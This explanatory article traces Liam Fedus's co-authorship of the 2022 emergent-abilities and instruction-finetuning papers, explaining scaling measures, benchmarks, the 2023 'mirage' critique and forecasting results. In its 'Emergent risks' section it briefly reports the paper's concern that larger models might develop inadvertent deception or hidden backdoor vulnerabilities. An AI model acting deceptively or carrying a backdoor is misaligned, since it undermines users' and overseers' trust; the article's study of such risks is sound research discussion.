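# Liam Fedus as co-author of the 2022 papers on emergent abilities and instruction finetuning

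## Background: Fedus, his part in the papers, and how scale was measured

William "Liam" Fedus is a machine learning researcher who worked at Google Brain, led post-training at OpenAI and then co-founded Periodic Labs, a company that applies AI to physics and chemistry. In 2022 he co-authored two papers about how language models change as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that some abilities are missing in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. A few months later, in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues reported that further training on many tasks phrased as instructions improves models of very different sizes. Critics disputed the first paper in 2023, calling emergence a "mirage" created by the choice of metric, and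 researchers have since been trying to find out how well anyone can forecast a larger model's abilities.

### From physics to post-training

In a statement quoted in McKay's *OpenAI's Post-Training Head Liam Fedus Departs to Launch AI-Powered Materials Science Startup*, Fedus says he studied physics as an undergraduate. He earned his doctorate at the Université de Montréal. His early papers have little to do with large language models. The computer science bibliography dblp, under *William Fedus*, lists papers from 2017 to 2020 on generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks that train against each other) and on reinforcement learning in Atari games, often with Yoshua Bengio and Hugo Larochelle. The profile site The Org, under *William Fedus*, lists him at Google from June 2016 to July 2022.

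Fedus made his name there with the Switch Transformer, which he introduced in 2021 with Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer. The transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. An ordinary, "dense" transformer uses all of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) on every token, which is a word or a piece of one. In a Switch Transformer, some layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to just one of them. A layer with 64 experts therefore has about 64 times the parameters of a layer with one, but uses hardly any more arithmetic per token. This let the three researchers build models with more than a trillion parameters. Fedus is the paper's first author, and a conference biography, HumanX's *William (Liam) Fedus*, credits him with leading the project.

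Fedus moved to OpenAI in 2022, in September according to The Org, and worked on ChatGPT, which came out that November. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, he described how the team made it. They began with a pretrained model, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it on example inputs with the answers they wanted. Then people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. The team trained a reward function on those choices and used reinforcement learning to make the model favor answers that the function scored highly. The training that follows pretraining is called post-training, and the stage with example answers is closely related to the instruction finetuning that Chung and colleagues were studying at Google.

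Zoph had also gone to OpenAI, where he ran post-training. Fortune (2024) reported that he resigned in late September 2024, on the same day as the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew. Fedus took over the team in October, as McKay reported in *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs*. According to The American Bazaar (2025), Fedus left in March 2025 to found Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a physicist from Google DeepMind and an old colleague with whom he had co-authored a 2021 paper on training and scaling image-recognition networks.

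### What the record shows of his part in the two papers

There is little record of what Fedus contributed to the two papers. He is the last of sixteen authors on the emergence paper, whose main text and acknowledgements do not describe individual contributions, and the sixth of 31 on the instruction-finetuning paper. Jason Wei, the first author on emergence and the last on instruction finetuning, did most of the public explaining. He and Yi Tay wrote Google's blog post about emergence, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), in which they thank Fedus and the thirteen other co-authors without singling out anyone's contribution. Wei later wrote the public defence of the idea against its critics.

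Fedus's place as the last name on *Emergent abilities of large language models* (2022) doesn't establish his role in the paper. In much of machine learning, the first author does the largest share of the work and the last supervises it, so Fedus may have been the senior figure. But the name just before his is that of Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, so last place can't simply mark rank. Groups also settle the order in different ways, and outsiders seldom learn which way they chose. Google's own web page for the paper lists only eleven of the sixteen names, alphabetically by first name, with Zoph at the top and Fedus in the middle, so the order there doesn't show who contributed what.

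The central idea of the emergent abilities paper also came partly from outside its author list, so even a full account of who drafted which paragraph would not fully explain its origin. Wei and colleagues describe their paper as a survey of existing results, with no new methods or models. They adapted their general definition of emergence from a 2022 essay by Jacob Steinhardt, who took it from the physicist Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" (1972). They credit Deep Ganguli and colleagues with the observation that some task scores cannot be predicted.

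The instruction finetuning paper appeared in October 2022, when, according to The Org, Fedus had already left Google. The published version of the emergence paper cites it, so that version must date from October 2022 or later, but it still lists his Google address. The address probably records where he did the work.

Fedus was familiar with the material. He co-authored the paper on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that supplies several of the examples in the emergence paper. The bibliography csauthors, under *William Fedus*, also lists him on the paper that introduced BIG-Bench, the test collection from which many of the other examples come. In 2023 he co-authored a follow-up that applied instruction finetuning to sparse models like the Switch Transformer. As a co-author of the two 2022 papers, he shares responsibility for their claims, but this doesn't show that he originated them.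 A claim can be attributed to Fedus personally only where he made it under his name alone.

### How researchers measured scale

Scale means the size of a training effort, and there is more than one way to measure it. The simplest is to count the model's **parameters**, the values adjusted to fit the data. The straight line *y = ax + b* has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters.

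The other usual measure is training compute, in **FLOPs**, the number of arithmetic operations that the whole of training takes. For a dense transformer a common approximation is

*C ≈ 6ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token (a multiplication and an addition) and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so *C* is about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³. Wei and colleagues list it at 3.1 × 10²³.

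Wei and colleagues plot most of their results against training FLOPs and repeat the plots with parameters in an appendix. The curves look much alike because most developers of dense models had increased both together. But DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla only 70 billion, and both took about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, since DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text. Sparse models have many more parameters than dense ones for the same compute, and here the paper cites Fedus's own Switch Transformer. Wei and colleagues conclude that no single number captures scale adequately and that it may be wise to treat emergence as a function of several correlated variables. If an ability appears at a certain parameter count in one family of models, it need not appear at the same count in another.

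Pretraining has its own measure of success, the **cross-entropy loss**. At each position in a text the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next:

*L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)*

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *xₜ* is the token at position *t*. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that word is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11, and a lower loss is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely words.

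A **scaling law** is a fitted curve that predicts this loss from scale. In its simplest form it is a power law, *L = aC⁻ᵇ*, with *a* and *b* estimated from small training runs. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.9 (so *b* is about 0.046). If a small model has a loss of 3.0, one with ten times the compute should reach 2.7, and one with a hundred times should reach 2.43. The developer can calculate this before training either larger model. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

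All this is about loss on general text, but people who use a model care about its **downstream performance**, its score on a task they want done. Two earlier papers Fedus co-wrote had already given reasons not to equate the two. In *Scale Efficiently* (2021), where he is fourth of ten authors, Yi Tay and colleagues compared the pretraining results of deeper and wider transformers with their results after finetuning (further training on particular tasks). They found that the finetuned score depended on a model's shape as well as its size. In *Designing Effective Sparse Expert Models* (2022), better known by the name of its model, ST-MoE, Zoph and colleagues, with Fedus last of eight, studied sparse models and found that a strong pretraining result did not ensure a strong result after finetuning.

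Both papers show that Fedus and several of his co-authors had worked on cases in which the quantity that scaling laws predict was an imperfect guide to the quantity people wanted. Neither paper is about abilities that appear suddenly, and it would be a stretch to call them forerunners of the emergence claim.

### How researchers tested the models

The emergence paper relies mostly on **few-shot prompting**, which GPT-3 made popular. The experimenter puts a few solved examples in the model's input, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a capable model continues with "maison". The model's parameters don't change. The method is called one-shot prompting when there is a single example, and zero-shot when there is an instruction but no examples.

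**Instruction finetuning** changes a pretrained model's parameters by training it further on many tasks written as instructions with example answers. One instruction might be "Is this review positive or negative? The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", with the answer "negative". Developers hope the model will then follow instructions for tasks not included in this further training, such as summarising a letter.

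A **chain of thought** is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Asked how many pens are left if someone buys three boxes of four and loses two, a model might write "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10" and then "10". In 2022, experimenters usually got models to do this by including worked steps in the prompt's examples.

One metric for scoring the answers was **exact match**, which gives credit only if the whole answer is correct. For 17 × 24, the answer 408 earns one point, while 409 earns none, the same as 7. The rule is easy to apply and often sensible, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from an answer that is far off, and much of the later dispute is about this limitation.

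Two collections of tests recur throughout. **MMLU** (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. A physics question might be which unit measures force, with the joule, newton, watt and pascal as options. **BIG-Bench** is a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 varied tasks. In one, the model has to recover a word from its scrambled letters ("pplea" for "apple"), and in another it has to answer questions in Persian.

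Guessing earns about 25% on MMLU, where each question has four options, but practically zero on three-digit addition problems from BIG-Bench, which are graded by exact match. When Wei and colleagues call an ability absent, they mean that the model scores about as well as guessing would.

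## 2022: what the two papers claimed

### The definition and the evidence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it, in this sense, and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays flat at the level of guessing and then, past some threshold, climbs well above it. They call this a phase transition, a physics term for changes like water freezing.

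"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also claims that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the smaller models, which does not strictly follow from its definition of emergence. Forecasters cannot extrapolate from a score that stays at chance, but some other measurement of the same small models might still have shown that the ability was coming. Much of the later dispute is about whether such a measurement exists.

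"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" came out in June 2022. It is a survey, so its evidence is limited to the model sizes other teams had already built.

One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a BIG-Bench arithmetic test that involves adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improve sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, shows the same jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs, roughly five times the compute.

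On MMLU, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less average no better than guessing across the 57 subjects. At 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs they do far better. Wei and colleagues find this striking because it could mean that a model needs to pass this threshold before it can answer knowledge questions across many fields, at least if it can't look anything up. Gopher and Chinchilla improve most in the humanities and social sciences, and least in science and mathematics.

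In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" means different things in a sentence about a river and one about a loan. With a single example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that their model failed because it reads text only from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The developers' diagnosis was reasonable but wrong, or at least the change they proposed was unnecessary, which is a good reason not to treat a failure at one scale as a permanent limit.

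How sudden these jumps look depends on how many models were available to test near the threshold. The table below uses the model sizes and compute that Wei and colleagues list.

| Test | Model family | Largest model near chance | Next model, clearly above chance | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2 |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 |
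| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66 |

GPT-3's arithmetic scores jump abruptly, within a single doubling of compute. For MMLU, no Gopher or Chinchilla model falls in the wide gap between chance and success, so the scores could have jumped at one point in that gap or climbed steadily through it. In both cases the "threshold" is the size of the first successful model, which may be well above the smallest size that would have worked.

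Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it does nothing for small models, or harms them, but helps large ones. Their main example is chain of thought, which they found helped LaMDA with math word problems only from about 10²³ FLOPs. Wei and his co-author Rishi Bommasani gave a threshold ten times lower, 10²², in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), so any one of these figures is only a rough guide. The thresholds are not always large. Finetuning a model to write out its working for eight-digit addition already helped at 40 million parameters.

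To see how common emergence was, the authors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Their lists contain 67 emergent tasks, 58 on which scores rose smoothly with scale and 45 on which no model beat guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, including 27 on which models beat guessing but scores did not correlate with scale. The authors acknowledge that calling a score "near-random" is a matter of judgment, and two of them had to agree on each task they labelled emergent.

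They then looked for a pattern in which kinds of task were emergent and found no clear one. Analogical reasoning and emotional understanding had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, which surprised them because some of the earliest known examples of emergence came from arithmetic. So even a reader who accepted every case in the paper could not use it to predict which ability was likely to appear next.

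### What the authors conceded

Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data or a better training method could lower it. Their evidence is 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beats chance while two larger models, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, do not. PaLM also had slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from more multilingual text and computer code, or from the way it splits numbers into digits. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, because training a new model for each would have cost too much.

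In "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", Fedus and his co-authors also considered whether the choice of metric was producing the jumps in performance. If a model has to write a long answer and earns credit only for an exact match, it can get steadily better at the parts while its score stays at zero. To check, they measured cross-entropy loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks that were emergent in LaMDA. Three of the tasks required the model to write an answer, for example by unscrambling a word, and the other three were multiple choice.

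"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" considered two explanations for the small models' flat scores on six tasks. If the loss also stayed flat, the small models weren't improving, but if it fell, they were improving in a way the score didn't measure. The loss fell on all six tasks. This is a substantial concession, and critics in 2023 heavily emphasized the same idea.

But a model's loss can fall without the model getting closer to solving the task. Suppose a model answers questions with two options, puts 99% of its probability on one of them each time, and is right half the time. Its average loss is about 2.31. A model that gives both options 50% on every question has a loss of only 0.69, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Wei and colleagues found something like this in the three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, its probabilities became less extreme, and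 the average loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones. Accuracy rose sharply only at the scale where the losses for right and wrong answers began to separate.

The authors thought the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps. Many of their examples, including MMLU and Word in Context, are multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right. The jumps also remained when they scored three tasks with written answers using metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with the correct one. And even if exact match hides gradual progress on the steps of a problem, that doesn't explain why the quality of those steps rises above chance when it does.

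The argument from multiple choice is weaker than it looks, because accuracy is also all-or-nothing. A model that assigns 49% probability to the right option and 51% to the wrong one gets no credit for coming close. The partial-credit result is better evidence, but it covers only three tasks. The paper's most cautious claim is that its loss curves gave no straightforward way to predict where a score would start to rise sharply, and that claim seems to me the most secure.

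"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" offers little alternative explanation. A problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps might need a network with at least about that many layers, and a test of factual knowledge might need enough parameters to store the facts. The paper presents these as intuitions about particular tasks.

### Emergent risks

If useful abilities can appear without anyone training for them, harmful ones might too. Wei and colleagues discuss this briefly, mostly by reviewing earlier studies of how known harms vary with model size. Larger models did better on a test of gender bias in occupations, but on another test bias could grow with scale when the context was ambiguous. Larger models could also produce more toxic text, though a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior reduced this. They were also more likely to memorize their training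 data, but removing duplicates from the data can lessen the problem.

Whether larger models were more truthful depended on the test. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat these falsehoods. On a multiple-choice version, however, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher did much better than chance, while smaller Gopher models did not.

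"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dangers that might exist only in future models, including inadvertent deception, hidden "backdoor" vulnerabilities and the synthesis of harmful content. It mentions data filtering, forecasting, governance and automated searches for harmful behavior as ways to find or reduce such risks. It also notes that research on emergent abilities gives people a reason to build bigger models.

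None of the harms reviewed in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a clear case of a danger that was absent in small models and suddenly appeared in larger ones. The paper says these risks matter whether or not they fit the definition of emergence. Its case for emergent risk is therefore an argument by analogy with abilities. The analogy is reasonable, because a developer who can't foresee which useful skills a model will have is poorly placed to rule out harmful ones.

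### Instruction finetuning and the threshold that moved

The emergence paper's list of techniques includes instruction finetuning, with a threshold of 68 billion parameters. The figure comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a Google model called FLAN. The team grouped 62 existing datasets into twelve types of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one type, such as translation, they left every dataset of that type out of the finetuning, so a good score meant that the model had learned something about following instructions in general.

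The largest FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The team then repeated the finetuning on models of five sizes. It improved performance on unseen types of task at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 8 billion and below. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 tasks in this experiment had used up the small models' capacity, leaving no room for the general skill of following instructions.

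Chung, Fedus and their colleagues published the instruction finetuning paper in October 2022. According to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, they finetuned Google's PaLM, its variant U-PaLM and the open-source T5 on 1,836 tasks. The mixture included nine datasets with chains of thought. The models ranged from 80 million to 540 billion parameters, and Chung wrote in a post that The Decoder quotes that all of them benefited significantly.

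Flan-PaLM, the finetuned PaLM, scored 75.2% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. A small group of twenty people preferred its answers to the original PaLM's nearly 80% of the time on creative tasks, reasoning in context and especially complex reasoning. The finetuned model could also reason step by step when asked to, without worked examples in the prompt.

The Decoder reports a large improvement from no finetuning to 282 tasks and only a small one from there to 1,836. The extra tasks could still have been useful. *The Flan Collection* (2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports finetuning T5 models of five sizes on between 8 and 1,873 tasks. Scores on unseen tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 8 tasks to 282 takes about five doublings, while going from 282 to 1,836 takes fewer than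 three, even though it adds far more tasks.

In a year, the smallest model known to benefit from instruction finetuning went from 68 billion parameters to 80 million, about 850 times smaller. The emergence paper cites two results between those sizes. In one study, finetuning worked on an 11-billion-parameter T5. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work, finetuning and human feedback led raters to prefer a 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones.

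The comparison with FLAN does not isolate the effect of any one change, because the models, the finetuning tasks and the tests all differed. FLAN is a decoder-only model, which reads strictly from left to right. T5 is an encoder-decoder, which reads the whole input in both directions before generating output, and Wei and colleagues note that such models typically do better after finetuning. Chung and colleagues also used far more tasks, including some with chains of thought.

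Architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Decoder reports that PaLM models of every size benefited from finetuning, and PaLM is decoder-only like FLAN. The smallest PaLM has 8 billion parameters, the size at which finetuning had hurt FLAN. It also now looks doubtful that 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model that size. In *The Flan Collection*, only the smallest T5 stopped improving on unseen tasks before the full set of 1,836 tasks. The other sizes, most of them well below 8 billion parameters, were still improving. Small models may well run out of capacity eventually, but apparently only after many more tasks than the FLAN team had supposed.

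The threshold of 68 billion parameters applied to one recipe used on one family of models. Within months, smaller models could follow instructions too. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues wrote about thresholds, but it makes their list of thresholds much less useful for deciding what small models can't do, because a model that lacks an ability today may need only different training.

### What forecasters expected

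Jacob Steinhardt, whose essay had supplied the definition of emergence, was running a forecasting contest on MMLU. In August 2021, when the best score was about 44%, he asked paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict the record for June 2022. As he recounts in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), they predicted 57.1%. Chinchilla reached 67.5%, a score they had considered very unlikely.

These forecasts don't directly test the claim about emergence. The contestants predicted what laboratories would build and publish by a certain date, whereas Wei and colleagues asked what a model of a given scale could do. A forecaster who was right about scaling could still make a wrong prediction by misjudging how much a company would spend.

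In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own prediction for June 2023, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). He estimated that the MMLU record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, allowed for some slowing, and looked for easy improvements that nobody had yet made, such as finetuning, which seemed to add about ten points. In a table in his post, a finetuned GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters scored 43.2%, almost the same as the 43.9% of the full 175-billion-parameter model with only examples in the prompt. According to the emergence paper, models of that smaller size were at chance on MMLU, so here too the threshold depended on the training.

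Steinhardt's median forecast was 82%, close to that of the forecasting site Metaculus, while Hypermind's was 72.5%. Flan-PaLM passed the Hypermind figure in October with 75.2%, eight months before the forecasts' target date. Finetuning doesn't explain all of the rise from Chinchilla's 67.5%, because PaLM was also trained with more than four times as much compute.

GPT-4 then set the MMLU record used to judge the forecasts, 86.4%, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. It had not been finetuned for the test, and Steinhardt attributed the gain mainly to scale in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The result was at the 66th percentile of his forecast and far outside Hypermind's distribution. Other forecasters had also been cautious in 2022. Domain experts in a tournament described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gave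 the MMLU outcome a probability of 25%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave it 7.2%.

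## 2023: the mirage critique and the replies

In April 2023, less than a year after the emergence paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford offered another explanation for the jumps it reported. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that common scoring rules can turn a model's gradual improvement into an abrupt jump in its score. They used "emergent" to mean sharp and unpredictable, which is narrower than the 2022 definition. They did not dispute that large models can do things small ones can't.

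### How steady progress can look like a jump

The argument starts from scaling laws. Write ℓ for a model's loss per token on some task, and suppose that it falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, for example as a power law:

*ℓ = (N/c)^α*, with *α* negative

Because the loss *ℓ* is a negative logarithm, the chance *p* of getting a single token right is *e^(−ℓ)*, which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls.

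Now suppose the answer is *L* tokens long and the metric is exact match. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is about *p^L*, while the expected number of wrong tokens is *L(1 − p)*. For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right (*p*) | Loss per token | Exact-match score (*p*⁵) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
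| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token and adds 14 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes one more and adds 42 points.

A small test can then make the 3% look like zero. On 20 questions, a model with a true score of 3% has a better than even chance of getting nothing right. On 1,000 questions it would get about 30 right, enough to show that the ability is present. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a problem of resolution, since a test with *n* questions cannot detect differences smaller than 1/*n*. Testing only a few large models makes the problem worse, because the graph then leaves out much of the rise in scores.

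*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* says in a footnote that the independence assumption is not true, but defends it on the grounds that the resulting curves look like the published ones. The assumption can make a big difference. A model that gets the whole answer right half the time, and every token wrong otherwise, also has a *p* of 0.5, but its exact-match score is 50%. When mistakes cluster like this, *p^L* overstates how much exact match lowers the score.

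The formula also doesn't specify how fast *p* should rise. If loss shrank by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier example of a scaling law, getting from 0.5 to 0.9 would take about 18 tenfold increases. GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply within a single doubling. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and their argument requires only that loss on the task itself fall smoothly. But that loss must sometimes fall far more steeply than loss on general text, and they don't explain the timing of the fall.

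### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 because OpenAI let outsiders query it. They asked its models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, with two solved examples in the prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped with scale. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and found that performance improved steadily with scale.

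They also kept exact match as the metric and generated more test problems. Every model now scored above chance, and scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p^L* predicts. This is better evidence than the change of metric, because it shows progress on the same metric that had seemed to show none. But the curves have only four points, with no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues list four-digit addition as emerging at 175 billion, so the curves miss most of the range in which it would have emerged.

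Jason Wei answered the critics in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He states that the post doesn't represent his employers, and he doesn't claim to speak for his co-authors either, so his arguments can't be attributed to Fedus. Fedus does not seem to have replied to the critique in public. Buteau's *Lessons from Liam Fedus*, a compilation of Fedus's public statements and papers, has a single entry on emergent abilities, taken from the 2022 paper.

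Wei first replies that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Miranda disagrees in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), pointing out that a student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit in an exam. Both seem right, for different purposes. A teacher gives partial credit to find out what the student has learned, and a forecaster can use it the same way, but someone using a model to do their accounts needs the right total.

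Token edit distance is an odd measure of closeness, though. If each digit is one token, 978 and 379 are equally close to 378, and 999 has no digits in common with 1000.

Hu, Liu and colleagues, a group led from Tsinghua University, found a way to keep requiring exact answers and still detect early progress in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). They rejected the change of metric because a smoother metric doesn't explain a sudden rise in the metric people care about, but they accepted the point about resolution. They had models attempt each problem repeatedly, up to about 100,000 times, until they got it right, rather than writing more problems. A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts has an estimated success rate of 0.002%, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

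Under the *p^L* model, the negative logarithm of the success rate is a power law in *N*, so it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and extended the line from the smaller ones to predict the largest model's score on a coding test. The prediction was off by 0.05%.

This supports Schaeffer and colleagues on that test, but some tasks did not fit the line. Performance on them rose smoothly but at an increasing rate, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". They ruled out multi-step reasoning as the explanation. Their method works only on tests where guessing scores zero, so it could not settle the argument about multiple-choice tests like MMLU.

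### BIG-Bench under other metrics

Outsiders could not query most of the other models in the emergence paper, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results for those models. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, but in Wei's own hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only four of them. Two of those, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This is suggestive, but it needs a comparison with how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most emergent tasks will too.

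The researchers also used the Brier score to rescore multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. For two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 49% to 51%, a wrong answer becomes a right one, but the Brier score improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

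Like a lower loss, a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is closer to answering correctly. Wei and colleagues had already seen LaMDA's probabilities become less extreme with scale, so some of the smooth improvement may come from the model becoming less overconfident in its guesses, which wouldn't be a sign that accuracy was about to rise.

In his reply, Wei points to BIG-Bench tasks where performance still jumps under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer in an appendix, which shows that BLEU and ROUGE, two of the 2022 paper's partial-credit metrics, can themselves produce sharp jumps. BLEU rewards matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. In simulations, a version of ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

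Wei's evidence from the loss is harder to dismiss. On a task of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, LaMDA's loss falls slowly at first, then sharply at about the scale where its score starts to rise quickly. Exact-match scoring can't explain that change, because the loss doesn't depend on the scoring metric.

Wei also cites tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. If *p* keeps rising, *p^L* does too, so a strict metric can't turn steady improvement into a dip. These curves are good evidence that models don't always improve smoothly on a task, but they don't show that the recovery was unpredictable.

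Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that jumps remain in the literature even with continuous metrics or one-step predictions. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes that the choice of metric explains some cases but not all. However, some of its evidence comes from sudden changes during a single training run rather than jumps between finished models of different sizes.

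### Making jumps on purpose

For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce abrupt jumps in vision models by changing only the metric. They chose vision models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported such jumps in them.

The researchers trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff they had chosen, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They did the same with transformers that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but the score jumped when the network had to get several characters right to earn any credit.

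These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to create a jump, but they can't show that one created every jump reported in 2022. The authors write that they are not claiming language models cannot display emergent abilities, only that some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. They also softened their wording after the May 2023 preprint, where they called the metric the source of GPT-3's emergent arithmetic. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they wrote that the choice of metric can explain the observation.

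### When every step has to be right

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), accepts the mathematics of the critique but doesn't think it makes all emergence a mirage. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle, which is what matters to someone who has to get over it, rises abruptly.

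Many real tasks consist of steps that must all succeed. In a long chain of thought, for example, an early mistake can make the later steps wrong too. In such cases *p^L* describes both the task and the metric, and a more lenient metric would only hide the model's failure.

This makes forecasting difficult even when the underlying trend is smooth. Suppose forecasters correctly predict that the next model's success rate on each step will rise from 90% to 99%. If the steps are independent, its success on a five-step task goes from 59% to 95%. On a 50-step task it goes from 0.5% to 61%, and on a 500-step task from almost zero to 0.7%. To predict what the new model can do, the forecasters also need to know how many steps each task takes and how hard those steps are. Barak points out that people may not know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. So a developer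 might predict a model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of Stanford slides by the ReFORM Reading Group, raises a more basic doubt about whether the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities at all. Addition fits this description unusually well because the answer is a short string with one correct value at each position. The right tokens for a good research plan are much less clear.

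### Did the critique remove the worry about surprises?

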